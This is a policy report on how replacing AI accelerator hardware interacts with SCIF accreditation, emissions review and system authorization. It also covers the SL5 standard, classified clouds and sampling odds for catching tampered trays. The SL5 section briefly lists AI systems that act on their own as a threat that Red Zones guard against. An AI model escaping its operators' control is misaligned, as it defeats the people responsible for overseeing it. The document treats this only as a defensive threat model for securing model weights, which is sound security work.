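# Keeping a secure facility accredited while AI hardware changes

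## What is approved when a secure facility is accredited

A sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF, is a room or building that the United States government has approved for its most tightly held intelligence. This approval is called facility accreditation. An official checks the facility against a common set of security standards and, if it meets them, accredits it in its condition at that time. Both agencies and the companies that work for them have SCIFs. Fisher (2026), in *Modernizing the Secure Area*, puts the number of secure areas in the American private sector at over ten thousand, including the Defense Department's more common and less strict "open storage areas".

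Suppose a tray of accelerators fails in a SCIF's cluster of AI computers. (Accelerators are the chips, usually GPUs, that do the main computation when people train or use an AI model.) A technician shuts the tray down, disconnects its coolant hoses and network cables, replaces it with an identical one, loads the approved firmware and puts the new tray into service. The walls, door and alarms have not changed. But the new tray came from outside the facility, the old one is waiting to leave with drives that may hold secret data, and the computer system now contains a new device.

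The facility accreditation covers the room, an emissions review covers the signals its equipment gives off, and a system authorization covers the computers. Whether the room is still in its approved state therefore depends on which approval is meant. Different people grant these approvals, and each has its own paperwork.

### The room

The rules for the room start with Intelligence Community Directive 705, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities*, a document of a few pages that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued in May 2010. The directive allows agencies to process, store, use or discuss sensitive compartmented information only in a SCIF that is already accredited. The head of an intelligence agency has the power to accredit and may delegate it to one named person, the accrediting official. That official may delegate decisions about particular rooms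 but remains responsible for all of them. The accrediting official cannot grant waivers, which have to come from the agency head or a different senior official.

Two standards implement the directive. ODNI's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), known as ICS 705-1, covers the construction and protection of the room. ICS 705-2 covers accreditation and reciprocal use, which means that a room accredited by one intelligence agency is accepted by the others, as the Federation of American Scientists' *ODNI Issues New Security Standards for Intel Facilities* (2010) explained when both standards came out. The practical details are in a longer handbook, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021).

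ODNI's 21-page *SCIF Fixed Facility Checklist* is the record of an accreditation. It describes the fences and guards around the building, the materials of the walls, floor and ceiling, the ducts that pass through them, the locks and hinges on the doors, the make and model of the alarm equipment, the response time of the guards, the soundproofing and the machines for destroying classified material. Its "Telecommunication Systems and Equipment Baseline" section covers telephones, answering machines, office printers and copiers, video-conference systems, television receivers and automated building controls. The form has fields for a copier's make, model and serial number, but none for servers or accelerators. The closest match is a question about automated environmental systems, whose examples include power control units and uninterruptible power supplies. The networked controls of a liquid-cooling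 plant would probably belong there.

So swapping in the new tray does not make any entry on the checklist false. The form's front page has one box for a final accreditation and another for an "Update/Page Change", and the directive gives agencies 30 days to send new or changed information about a SCIF to a central inventory. The rules and the accrediting official's judgment determine which changes can be treated as an update and which require the room to be accredited again.

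### The signals

If the facility processes classified information electronically, as any working AI cluster in a SCIF would, the last item on the checklist leads the applicant to complete a separate TEMPEST checklist. TEMPEST is the study and control of unintended emissions, electromagnetic and otherwise, that could reveal what a machine is processing. A government specialist, the certified TEMPEST technical authority, reviews the risk and decides on countermeasures, such as shielding in the walls, filters on the power lines or rules about where equipment can be placed. The completed TEMPEST checklist and the specialist's decision are the record of this review.

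Because the specialist is judging a risk, rooms end up with different protection. Many SCIFs now in use do not seem to be Faraday cages, metal enclosures that radio waves cannot cross, although Fisher describes a finished SCIF as essentially one. The Fixed Facility Checklist lists radio protection for windows as a yes-or-no item. Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025), three lawyers at Holland & Knight, warned in *Leasing SCIF Space* that many existing SCIFs, if not most, would need a complete rebuild once shielding became compulsory, which would be very unlikely if they were already Faraday cages. Practice may be getting stricter. In March 2026 an industry representative told a federal advisory committee that a risk tool then in development was on course to label every case "high risk", according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory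 Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). He feared that companies would spend heavily on refitting rooms without knowing how large the danger was.

The emissions review matters for the tray in the example because, unlike the facility accreditation, it covers what the equipment radiates. An identical replacement should have emissions similar to the old tray's, but a new generation of hardware may not.

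### The computers

A system authorization is permission to run a particular computer system. An authorizing official signs it after an assessment of the system's security controls, which cover who can log in, what software may run, and what the system connects to. Practitioners shorten both "authorizing official" and "accrediting official" to "AO", which explains some of the confusion between the two approvals.

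Accrediting a facility also appears to take longer than authorizing a computer system. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency authorizes classified systems for many government contractors. Its representative told the March 2026 meeting that the contractors' program had about 4,550 active classified systems, that the agency had authorized 548 so far that fiscal year, and that the average case took 64 days against a limit of 90. The industry side said at the same meeting that facility accreditation takes 12 to 18 months. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the agency's average covers contractors' classified systems in general and not those in SCIFs. Still, if a company could get a changed computer system approved in two months but had to wait a year or more for a changed room, it would care a great deal which of the two its new hardware had changed.

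The agency that oversees a secure building may not have authority over the equipment used inside it. In the National Archives meeting transcript (2026), Leonard Moss, an industry committee member, described portable kits that let contractors reach the Defense Department's secret-level network from almost anywhere, including their homes. He wanted his staff to use the kits inside company buildings, where he could monitor them. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency oversees those buildings but is not the authorizing official for the kits, and Moss had no solution.

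Facilities and their computers are overseen separately even at the top of government. The Director of National Intelligence sets the rules for SCIFs. For the computers, *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (Edwards, 2026) reports that President Trump signed a policy in June 2026 that re-established the Committee on National Security Systems and made the director of the National Security Agency the national manager for national security systems. The policy sets up a single framework for military, intelligence and civilian networks that handle classified data, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *White House Centralizes Cyber Oversight of Nat Sec Systems*.

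The tray swap shows up most clearly in the system authorization, whose documents normally include an inventory of hardware and firmware. The new tray has its own serial number and copy of the firmware. The old tray has to be removed from the inventory, and somebody has to decide what happens to its drives.

### The version in force

Under the directive, a SCIF may keep operating under the requirements that applied at its latest accreditation. When it is reaccredited, it must meet the current requirements unless it gets a waiver. A hardware change large enough to trigger reaccreditation could therefore subject the facility to every requirement the government has added since its last accreditation, including any for shielding in the walls.

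Published accounts disagree about whether the rules have changed. Stolley and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that ODNI had overhauled Directive 705 earlier that year, in the largest update since 2010, and that shielding was now mandatory. Fisher describes a narrower change, a January 2025 memorandum that gave all SCIFs until the end of 2028 to meet Directive 705. The property firm Cushman & Wakefield reports in *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026) that a memorandum of May 4, 2026 withdrew the requirement for compliance plans on which contractors had based their 2028 timetable. Version 1.5.1 of the rules still applies, but a revision is coming, and accredited rooms will not be exempt from it.

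The property firm's account fits the official minutes better than the lawyers' does, although the firm has an interest in telling clients to keep building. In March 2026 industry was still waiting for a new ICS 705-1, which it expected in the first quarter, and no new version appears to have come out since. Stolley and colleagues most likely described forthcoming requirements as if they were already in force. The current rules are therefore the 2010 directive, with later technical amendments, and version 1.5.1 of the Technical Specifications, dated July 26, 2021. According to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's change history, version 1.5.1 added only a chapter on spaces for officers from close allies. The rest of the text is from version 1.5, which took effect in March 2020, before anyone was planning SCIFs around racks of liquid-cooled accelerators.

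### What changes in a cluster

Several accelerators sit on a tray, a shallow metal drawer that also holds ordinary processors, memory, storage drives and network ports. Trays stack in a rack, a cabinet somewhat taller than a person. Short links, mostly copper, connect the accelerators within a rack so that they can work almost as one machine. Optical fibers connect the racks through switches. Each rack needs a lot of power. In recent designs, air cannot remove the resulting heat, so pumps push liquid across metal plates on the chips and then through hoses and pipes to a heat exchanger, which transfers the heat to the building's cooling water.

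The tray swap is a repair, the like-for-like replacement of a failed part. Replacing a failed cable, pump or power supply would also be a repair. Recabling means moving or adding links so that the machines can work together in a different arrangement, even when nothing has broken. A hardware refresh replaces a whole generation of accelerators and their supporting equipment, and the new machines may differ from the old in power draw, cooling, weight and emissions. Building changes are changes to the walls, doors, ducts, pipes, power feeds and alarms, which the Fixed Facility Checklist records in detail.

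These categories overlap. A new fiber between two racks in the same room is only recabling, but a fiber that leaves the room must cross the perimeter. Denser racks need more power and coolant, and if the existing feeds and pipes cannot carry the load, larger ones have to come through a wall that an official has already approved. A hardware refresh can therefore require construction. Much of any conflict between accreditation and the pace of AI hardware will depend on how often this happens.

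### Why the question arises for AI companies

AI companies would use secure facilities to protect model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has, for most purposes, the model. The term Security Level 5, or SL5, comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines SL5 as security that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the world's most capable state hackers. It describes such an operation as the equivalent of a thousand people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

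A preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force (version 0.1, March 2026), a non-profit that works with engineers from the leading AI labs, draws on the SCIF rules for its building requirements. Protected model information may exist only inside a Red Zone, a hardened area that meets an "applicable subset" of Directive 705 and ICS 705-1. How much applies depends on whether a company wants to protect only against theft of weights and cryptographic keys, or also against sabotage, theft of research ideas and AI systems that act on their own. For machines that handle weights directly, the draft adds shielded enclosures around the racks, so changing a tray there would mean opening part of the emissions barrier.

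The accrediting official of a SCIF acts for a government agency and cannot waive the rules. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues instead gives the role to the company's own chief security officer or site security manager. This would change how accreditation works in practice, because the organization that wants its new accelerators running would also decide whether the room was still fit to hold them.

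The task force wants AI labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Cushman & Wakefield estimates that planning, building and accrediting a SCIF takes 12 to 24 months, or longer. If Red Zones take nearly as long, companies will have to build them well before they need them, and some of the hardware inside may be due for replacement by then.

No law or published contract appears to require an AI company to keep its own model weights in an accredited facility, though some contracts with intelligence agencies are secret and could include such a duty. Directive 705 applies to US intelligence agencies and the rooms they accredit for sensitive compartmented information, and a commercial model's value does not make it such information. The SL5 draft is not binding, and it acknowledges contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI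 but notes that this does not imply their endorsement. When an agency runs a company's model on sensitive compartmented information, however, the directive applies because of the data, and the work must take place in an accredited SCIF no matter who owns the model.

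## The view that hardware can change freely inside an accredited room

One view is that changing the hardware in a secure facility hardly conflicts with keeping it accredited. On this view, a SCIF's accreditation covers the room, so the people who use it can replace the computers as often as they like, provided they leave the walls, doors, ducts and alarms alone. Work in secure rooms already changes all the time. Fisher, who manages facility security at Honeywell Aerospace, mentions secure areas used for offices, laboratories and even manufacturing, and nobody could run a production line for long without moving or replacing equipment.

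The required contents of an accreditation letter support this view. ODNI's *Standards for the Accreditation and Reciprocal Use of Sensitive Compartmented Information* (2010), the original text of ICS 705-2, requires the letter to identify the SCIF, give its type, acoustic requirements and effective date, state that the room meets all the physical and technical standards, and describe any waivers. The letter doesn't have to list any computers. Neither does the government's central inventory of SCIFs, which records details such as each room's location, type, review dates and waivers, according to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center.

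But the same standard calls accreditation "the beginning of a life-cycle process of continuous monitoring and evaluation". The room stays under review after it is accredited, and several rules cover changes inside it.

### Reporting and reviewing changes

Each SCIF's security officer, who is responsible for running it from day to day, must immediately report to the accrediting official any change "affecting the security posture" of the SCIF, along with any steps taken to correct or offset it. The rule gives no examples, but it depends on a change's effect on security and does not exempt computers. A broken alarm would plainly count. An identical replacement tray probably would not, as long as the staff followed their procedures for bringing equipment in and taking drives out. A new generation of accelerators might, if it gave off stronger signals than the old one.

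The best support for replacing hardware freely comes from the rules on operating procedures. The security officer writes a manual for the SCIF, and the accrediting official approves it as part of the accreditation package. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center suggests that the manual cover subjects such as equipment maintenance, escorts, package inspections and the destruction of classified material. A company could describe a tray swap in the manual, get the official's approval once, and then make hundreds of swaps without asking again. The officer has to review the manual every year and send any revision to the official for approval, so a new kind of repair would need its own approval.

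Inspections are infrequent. The security officer inspects the SCIF once a year and sends the results to the accrediting official. The official or a designee must inspect it at least every five years, and sooner if the threat, the sensitivity of the work, past performance or modifications to the facility justify it. A company that replaced its accelerators every three years would install at least one new generation between two of the official's inspections held five years apart.

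The Fixed Facility Checklist sets no limit on how large a change its "Update/Page Change" box can cover. The checklists for ships and for compartmented areas, which are parts of a SCIF reserved for particular programs, have separate boxes for "Modified Facility" and "Page Change". So the forms' designers did distinguish altering a facility from correcting its paperwork, though the Fixed Facility Checklist does not have both boxes.

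The rules cover cables in more detail than computers. As far as possible, telecommunications cables should enter a SCIF through a single opening where staff can see them. From that point, staff must account for each unclassified copper or fiber cable with a label that gives its exact use. They must remove unused copper wires or, if they can't, strip, bundle and ground them at the point of entry. They must disconnect, cap and label unused fibers.

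Unencrypted cables that carry sensitive compartmented information from one SCIF to another need a protected distribution system, a physically safeguarded route that requires official approval. If a company spread one AI cluster over two accredited rooms, it would have to encrypt the links between them or protect their whole route. Neither requirement applies to links between racks in the same room.

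### What counts as a major modification

The most consequential rule, in the 2010 text of ICS 705-2, requires a SCIF to be reaccredited to current standards after "major modifications" or when the threat or the sensitivity of its programs changes. If new accelerators can count as a major modification, the case for replacing hardware freely largely fails.

Neither the 2010 standard nor the Technical Specifications' chapter on managing a SCIF defines "modification", but the way the documents use the word suggests construction. ODNI uses it for the work needed to change a room's type or use, for example from closed storage, where staff lock classified material away when they leave, to open storage, where it can stay out. The Fixed Facility Checklist puts construction and modification under one heading and includes a question about whether all construction followed the security plan. After a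 "significant" renovation, the accrediting official may order a technical surveillance countermeasures inspection, which is a search for hidden listening devices and similar weaknesses.

On this evidence, replacing racks inside unchanged walls is probably not a major modification, while cutting new openings for larger coolant pipes might be. The accrediting official still makes the final decision, and could reasonably doubt that a room with new power, cooling and racks was the same facility. Converting an existing SCIF to house an AI cluster could itself be a modification. Drives holding model weights stay in the racks overnight, so a room approved only for closed storage would presumably need a different type of approval.

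The other two triggers might affect AI companies more than hardware changes do. If a company moved a much more capable model into the room, the sensitivity of the work could rise even if the hardware stayed the same. New evidence that a foreign intelligence service was targeting the model could change the threat. These events may also coincide with a hardware refresh, because companies often buy new accelerators to run more capable models. An official might then have grounds to reaccredit the room even if the new machines did not count as a major modification.

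ODNI revised the 2010 standard in December 2016 and again on March 28, 2022. Adamo Security, a firm that builds SCIFs and advises their owners, summarizes the second revision in *What’s different in ICS 705-02, released in early 2022*. Its list of changes includes no definition of a major modification, but the rule still seems to apply. Adamo Security's *The ICD 705 de-accreditation process and how the facility can be re-accredited* lists major modifications among the reasons a room that has lost its accreditation would have to meet current standards to regain it. That article must be later than the 2022 revision, because it describes a rule on long-closed rooms that the revision introduced. This is secondhand evidence from a firm that sells accreditation services, but the firm has no obvious reason to misstate the point.

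One of the 2022 changes weakens the case for free replacement. An accreditation letter must now include an expiration date "when applicable", which Adamo Security says depends on when the contract is due to end. A contractor that wants to continue must ask for an extension at least 30 days before that date and needs a new letter of accreditation. The firm suspects that the government wants fewer accredited rooms standing idle. For a contractor with an AI cluster, the accrediting official therefore has to decide on the room again by a known date, even if no single hardware change was large enough to require a new decision.

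The next revision may go further. Stolley and colleagues, who are probably describing that revision in advance, mention more attention to inventory tracking and reporting but do not say what the inventory would cover. If it includes computers, the room's own records might have to be updated with each new generation of hardware. Practice may also vary between rooms, since Cushman & Wakefield finds that individual programs and the agencies behind them increasingly set compliance expectations.

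### Sorting the four kinds of change

The accreditation package contains one list of computers, in the TEMPEST checklist. The checklist requires floor plans showing the location of each piece of equipment that processes unencrypted national security information, along with its manufacturer, model, type and level of classification. A large facility can put the list in a spreadsheet. ODNI requires the accreditation documents to include a TEMPEST review, so accelerators are part of the package.

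The form's list does not require serial numbers, so every entry remains true when a technician replaces a failed tray with an identical one in the same place. Installing a new generation of hardware, however, makes the entries for the old models false. This difference between repairs and refreshes is missing from the argument based on the room alone.

The checklist also calls for a diagram of all the signal lines in the SCIF, including their routes and whether they carry unencrypted classified information. In an office, a security officer could draw this by hand. A cluster may have many thousands of links, and rearranging them could make the diagram outdated in an afternoon. An official might accept a drawing of the main cable routes instead, but the form doesn't provide for this. Other questions cover power lines, ducts and water pipes that leave the room, including their material and size.

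The table sorts the changes by the SCIF rules alone. The system authorization has requirements of its own, which a later section covers.

| Change | What the SCIF rules cover | Likely result for the room |
|---|---|---|
| Repair with an identical part | Approved maintenance procedures; control of storage media | No new approval |
| Recabling inside the room | The TEMPEST checklist's diagram of signal lines | Updated records |
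| Recabling across the perimeter | Labels for unclassified cables; protected routes for unencrypted links to another SCIF | Updated records, and approval for a protected route |
| Hardware refresh with no building work | The TEMPEST checklist's equipment list; a report if the security posture changes | Possible emissions review; reaccreditation unlikely |
| Building change | The Fixed Facility Checklist; a report if the security posture changes; possible inspections | Reaccreditation if the official judges the change to be major |

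Supporting equipment can complicate a simple hardware refresh. Anything with wireless technology needs approval from the accrediting official, the TEMPEST specialist and the official responsible for computer systems before it enters the SCIF. A wireless sensor inside a new cooling unit could be enough to require these approvals. The Fixed Facility Checklist must also identify every outside connection to the systems that control power, cooling and lighting, including connections for remote monitoring. If the supplier of a new cooling plant wants to monitor its pumps from the supplier's own office, someone must record the connection and explain how the facility will protect it.

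Building work brings delays that have little to do with accreditation. Stolley and colleagues advise contractors in leased buildings to check whether they need the landlord's consent for alterations, and to plan for temporary space, because they cannot renovate a SCIF for the new shielding while it is in use. Moving an office is a nuisance, but there may be no temporary space with enough power for a large cluster, in which case the company would have to shut it down during the work.

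### What happens if a room loses its approval

An accrediting official who finds the security of a SCIF unsatisfactory can suspend or revoke its accreditation. Everyone who uses the room must be told at once. The room closes until somebody corrects the problem, and all its sensitive compartmented information has to move to another SCIF.

In an office, this means carrying papers and drives down the corridor or across town, but in an AI cluster the material is spread over the drives of many machines. A company could copy the weights to a small store in another SCIF and erase or remove the rest, but to keep running the model at the same scale it would need a second accredited room with comparable hardware. If the room permanently loses its accreditation, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center requires the owner to dispose of or relocate the computers and drives as the official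 approves, and to request revocation of the computer system's own accreditation.

Suspensions over hardware seem to be rare. Adamo Security says rooms lose their accreditation mainly because they fail to maintain security requirements, which it describes as fairly uncommon, or because the program that used the room ends. Accreditation usually takes a year or more, but the firm says regaining it takes about two months on average, and sometimes only days, because the official already has the room on file. The two-month average mostly describes rooms that stood under guard between contracts, so it would not apply to a room with new walls and power feeds.

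The risk to an AI company is therefore small in any one year, but the consequences would be very costly. A sensible company would ask the accrediting official about a refresh before ordering the hardware, even if its lawyers were confident the rules allowed it.

### Classified supercomputers

The United States nuclear weapons laboratories already use accelerators for classified work on a large scale. The El Capitan supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has more than 44,000 of them. Venado, a smaller machine at Los Alamos National Laboratory, has run OpenAI models. Both machines began with unclassified research and moved to classified work in 2025.

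This order has security advantages. While a machine is new, the suppliers' engineers visit often, early faults appear and parts change frequently. If this happens before the machine holds any secrets, the period with the most activity carries the least risk. An AI company could treat a hardware refresh the same way, by installing and testing the new generation on a separate network and loading the protected weights only once the hardware worked reliably.

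To do that without a long interruption, the company would need enough space and power for two generations at once. Livermore had both. Its previous flagship, Sierra, entered service in 2018 and kept running while the laboratory installed El Capitan. But the laboratory had first nearly doubled the power supply to its computing building, so the change of generation did involve construction, which is where the SCIF rules are strictest.

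El Capitan and Venado show that the government can approve very large accelerator machines for secret work. They are weaker evidence about replacement, because both still use their first generation of hardware. The best evidence about repairs is that both machines keep running. Parts fail regularly in machines of this size, and neither laboratory could have kept its machine in service if every failure had led to a new approval of the building. The laboratories must therefore have some routine for replacing parts under the existing approvals.

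Drives complicate that routine. The Energy Department, which owns both laboratories, told the March 2026 advisory committee meeting that it had finalized procedures for cleaning solid-state drives after several kinds of data contamination. An industry member said at the same meeting that the Defense Department's work on similar contamination had stalled, according to the Information Security Oversight Office. A repair that is routine under Energy Department rules may therefore still be unsettled under Defense Department rules.

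The laboratories are also an imperfect match for a SCIF because they hold nuclear weapons data under the Energy Department's rules, not Directive 705. They face much the same problem of keeping secrets in a building full of changing hardware, but a different official decides by a different standard.

### Classified clouds

Commercial clouds are a longer-running precedent, and a closer one because a private company owns and runs the hardware. Amazon has offered a top-secret cloud to intelligence agencies since 2014 and a secret one since 2017. Servers rarely stay in commercial use that long, so Amazon has almost certainly replaced much of the original equipment while the service continued. This is the strongest evidence among the precedents that a company can renew hardware inside a highly secure facility, though it doesn't show how much review each replacement needed.

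The government is now extending such services to contractors. Konkel (2026) reported in *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* on June 30 that Amazon had opened a secret cloud for companies' own classified work and was offering intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits. A pilot program in the defense authorization act for 2025 lets small contractors and universities do secret and top-secret work on a provider's systems, so they don't have to build expensive facilities. In one version, presented by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency in March 2026, the customer's site stores no data and connects to the cloud under a single authorization.

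These arrangements move the conflict to the provider. The customer's room might hold only screens and network equipment and could stay the same for years, while the accelerators changed in the provider's data center. This might suit an agency that wants to use an AI model on secret data. It is less useful to an AI company that wants to guard its own weights, because the machines holding them would still need repairs and refreshes somewhere.

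On the same day as Amazon's announcement, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, announced a cloud it had set up with Amazon. NNSA (2026) describes it as the first cloud with an enterprise-wide authorization to process Secret/Restricted Data, a category of classified nuclear information. The cloud is meant to connect laboratories, plants and other sites, and to support engineering, simulation and data analysis. It will also hold the agency's first work for the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up science with AI. The authorization has already been granted, but the announcement is about the start of the service and does not cover how equipment gets in, who repairs it or what happens when Amazon wants to install newer accelerators.

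A proposal made a month later would test free replacement much more directly. CoreWeave, which rents accelerators to the largest AI labs, intends to run its platform inside SCIF-accredited data centers for intelligence agencies and the Defense Department, according to Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*. Its partner Leidos, a government contractor, would handle accreditation, secure architecture, cyber operations and integration with the agencies' work.

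CoreWeave's business depends on offering high-end accelerators, so it would have a strong reason to refresh the hardware often. It is leaving accreditation to a specialist, which fits Constantin's description of the constraint as "not chips but clearance". The companies announced the collaboration on July 30, 2026, and it has not yet produced evidence about repairs or refreshes in an accredited room. If it goes ahead, it would be most useful to learn whether the second generation of accelerators enters under the first generation's accreditation.

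Mondaq reported that NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 2026, gave White House officials 90 days to draw up a roadmap for advanced computing that includes commissioning high-security AI facilities. New buildings would at least give officials a chance to write rules for replacing hardware before the first racks arrive.

According to the National Law Review, a companion memorandum, NSPM-12, gave cloud providers accredited to host national security systems 120 days to submit "configuration baselines", descriptions of their systems' approved setup, to the Committee on National Security Systems. The committee will compare the baselines with its requirements. This supports the claim that a room's accreditation is mostly about the room, since the government checks the systems separately. It also means that a provider free to change its hardware under the SCIF rules may still have to justify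 the change under other rules.

### Limits of the precedents

The largest commercial AI clusters have several times as many accelerators as El Capitan. With more machines, more parts fail, and staff have to clean or destroy more drives and let more people in. A procedure that works for a few swaps a day might need a much larger staff at that size, even if every swap were routine.

AI companies also replace their hardware faster than Livermore does, as a later section explains. About six years passed between the arrival of Sierra and that of El Capitan, which gave Livermore time to plan the building work and review the new machine as a single project. An AI company may add a new generation to one part of a cluster while another part is still running the old one. An accrediting official would then face overlapping changes with no obvious moment to review them all.

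The laboratories and agencies also have large permanent staffs with security clearances, while an AI company's usual repair technicians may have none. Under the SCIF rules, uncleared people need a cleared escort at all times, and the security officer decides how many escorts are enough. Adamo Security says the speed of reaccreditation depends greatly on the accrediting official's caseload and relationship with the company. A weapons laboratory that works with the same department every day has an advantage over a company applying for its first SCIF.

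Finally, most of the records that could settle the matter are not public. They would show how many parts each operator replaced, which changes it reported and whether any refresh led to reaccreditation. Operators and agencies have good security reasons to withhold these details. But the public hears about services that run well, and probably never about a refresh that an official delayed or refused. The known precedents may therefore make hardware changes look easier than they are.

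## The view that every replacement carries security work

Even if a room never needs a new accreditation, someone has to decide whether each new tray is safe to bring in and whether each old one is safe to let out. On this view, those decisions are the main burden of changing hardware, because every part and every repair visit requires them. A foreign intelligence service that wanted the weights inside a well-built room might find it easier to tamper with a tray in transit than to break in.

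The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, consulted 21 experts in cyber and hardware security about threats to AI data centers. Its *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* lists tampering before installation among the neglected threats, and counts cables, cooling and power systems as targets along with the computers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes security guidance, has published similar concerns. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) describes the supply chain for AI hardware as concentrated and poorly secured, and reports that hardware in AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly. At one failure an hour, a facility would take in 24 replacement parts a day from that supply chain.

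The SL5 draft gives an idea of what the checking might involve. It adds requirements to NIST's general catalog of security controls, which has blanks for details such as how often to carry out a check. Each company chooses the values that the draft doesn't specify.

### From the supplier to the loading dock

Security work on a tray begins before the tray is built. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to require hardware security features in their purchase contracts for accelerators, and to discuss those features with chipmakers while the chips are still being designed. Companies would also keep an inventory of suppliers, assess them continuously and have them pass the requirements on to subcontractors. Checks would extend to fourth- and fifth-party suppliers. The draft suggests buying from lists of prequalified bidders and manufacturers. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, agrees that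 vetted sources can limit risk but treats such lists as one tool among many.

Most of this work is per supplier rather than per tray. A repeat order from a manufacturer already on the list adds little, so this step supports the view less than the later ones do. But a repair can bring in hardware with an unfamiliar history, because warranty replacements are often refurbished units that may have passed through a repair shop or another customer's data center. NIST's catalog lists a change of factory or seller as a reason to inspect a part.

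The draft has little on transport. It calls for chipmakers to guard against tampering during design, manufacturing and integration, and NIST's catalog adds delivery to that list. A company would have to decide for itself how to handle carriers, tamper-evident seals and records of who held the hardware in transit.

Before accepting a delivery, the company tests a sample of the accelerators. It checks that the host computer cannot read their protected memory, that they produce valid proofs of their identity and that they reject unsigned firmware. A small sample makes sense for this purpose because if a chip's design fails to protect its memory, every unit has the flaw, and one good test will find it. But the same test could easily miss an extra component that someone had soldered to a tray. Guo and Tomlinson note that many defective chips already escape manufacturing tests, even though nobody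 designed those defects to stay hidden.

Looking for tampering is a separate step. The draft calls for physical inspection of critical hardware before its first use and periodically afterwards, and names three techniques:

- Radiography produces X-ray images, which an inspector can compare with those of a unit known to be good.
- Material analysis checks what a part is made of. It often damages the part, so a company can't do it on every tray it means to use.
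- Electrical testing compares a part's signals and power use with the expected values.

None of these is certain to work. A change in a chip's silicon may not show up in an X-ray, and a comparison is only as reliable as the reference unit.

The draft's wording suggests that a company should inspect every critical component, but the control in NIST's catalog also allows random inspection, and the draft doesn't specify which applies. It sets no interval for the periodic inspections and no sample size for the acceptance tests, and refers companies to NIST's supply chain guidance. According to myctrl.tools' *Inspection Of Systems Or Components*, which reproduces that guidance, companies should also put inspection requirements into their contracts, but the guidance doesn't define "periodically" as a specific interval either.

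The SL5 Task Force updated the standard on June 4, 2026 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026, *About*), but the update does not seem to have filled the gap. The task force's *Security Architecture Overview* has the same requirements for suppliers, inspections and two-person presence as the March version, and its *Open Questions* does not mention how many units to inspect or how often.

### What a sample can find

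Suppose someone has altered a share p of a large batch of trays. A company picks n trays at random and inspects them with a test that never misses. Each tray it picks is clean with probability 1 − p, so all n are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one altered tray is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 0.1%, 100 inspections give the company about a 10% chance of finding an altered tray, and 3,000 give it about 95%. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance takes about 3/p inspections, so if 5% of the batch were counterfeit, about 60 inspections would be enough.

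Sampling therefore works well against counterfeiting and careless manufacturing, which affect many units. A spy needs to alter far fewer, because one altered tray might be enough to copy cryptographic keys or part of a model. The next table shows the chance of finding at least one altered tray in a batch of 10,000, again assuming a perfect test.

| Altered trays | 100 inspected | 1,000 inspected | 3,000 inspected | Inspections for a 95% chance |
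|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | About 300 |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 97% | About 2,600 |
| 3 | 3% | 27% | 66% | About 6,300 |
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 30% | 9,500 |

(Ten trays are 0.1% of the batch. The table has 97% for 3,000 inspections, slightly more than the formula gives, because the inspectors never pick the same tray twice.)

If only one tray is altered, the company has to inspect nearly the whole batch. A real test would do worse. If it missed half of the altered trays it examined, the chance of success in the 0.1% example would fall from 95% to about 78% after 3,000 inspections. If it also raised a false alarm on 1% of clean trays, the inspectors would have to investigate about 30 false alarms in a sample that contained, on average, only three altered trays.

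The calculation also assumes that the spy tampers at random and before the inspection. A capable spy would avoid both, and could wait until the inspectors had finished or alter a cable or power supply because the inspectors were concentrating on accelerators. They could also target repairs, since replacement trays arrive a few at a time. If a company receives ten in a week and inspects one, an altered tray has a 90% chance of being installed without inspection.

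Sampling could deter some spies even if it gave them only a 10% risk of being caught, because they might lose a method that took years to develop. An altered tray would also still have to get its data out of the building. Under the draft, the SL5 network is cut off from outside networks, and physical limits restrict how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Thiergart and colleagues still consider tampering dangerous, and warn that a backdoor added during manufacturing could bypass every other protection.

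To defend against the kind of attacker SL5 is meant to stop, a company would need to inspect every tray that will handle weights, but could inspect only a sample of less sensitive parts. This supports the view that each replacement requires its own security work, at least for the most important hardware.

### Getting the tray into the rack

The technician and the tray enter the Red Zone through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors with sensors to stop anyone from following an authorized person in. A tray should fit easily. A whole rack might not if the builders didn't allow for one, and delivering it could then require changes to the building.

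The draft bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones from the Red Zone. If a new part has a wireless chip, someone must physically remove or disable it.

Only people with the highest of the draft's five levels of vetting may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including suppliers' technicians and employees at the second-highest level, needs a continuous escort vetted at the highest level, and somebody must log everything the escorted person does. On a plain reading, a supplier's technician replacing one tray takes up the time of at least two of the company's most trusted employees.

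SCIFs already require escorts for uncleared visitors. New Zealand's rules for top-secret areas, published by its electronic intelligence agency, the GCSB, also allow only people with the right clearances to enter unescorted. The draft's requirement for a second authorized person is more demanding than its escort requirement because it applies even when no visitor is there.

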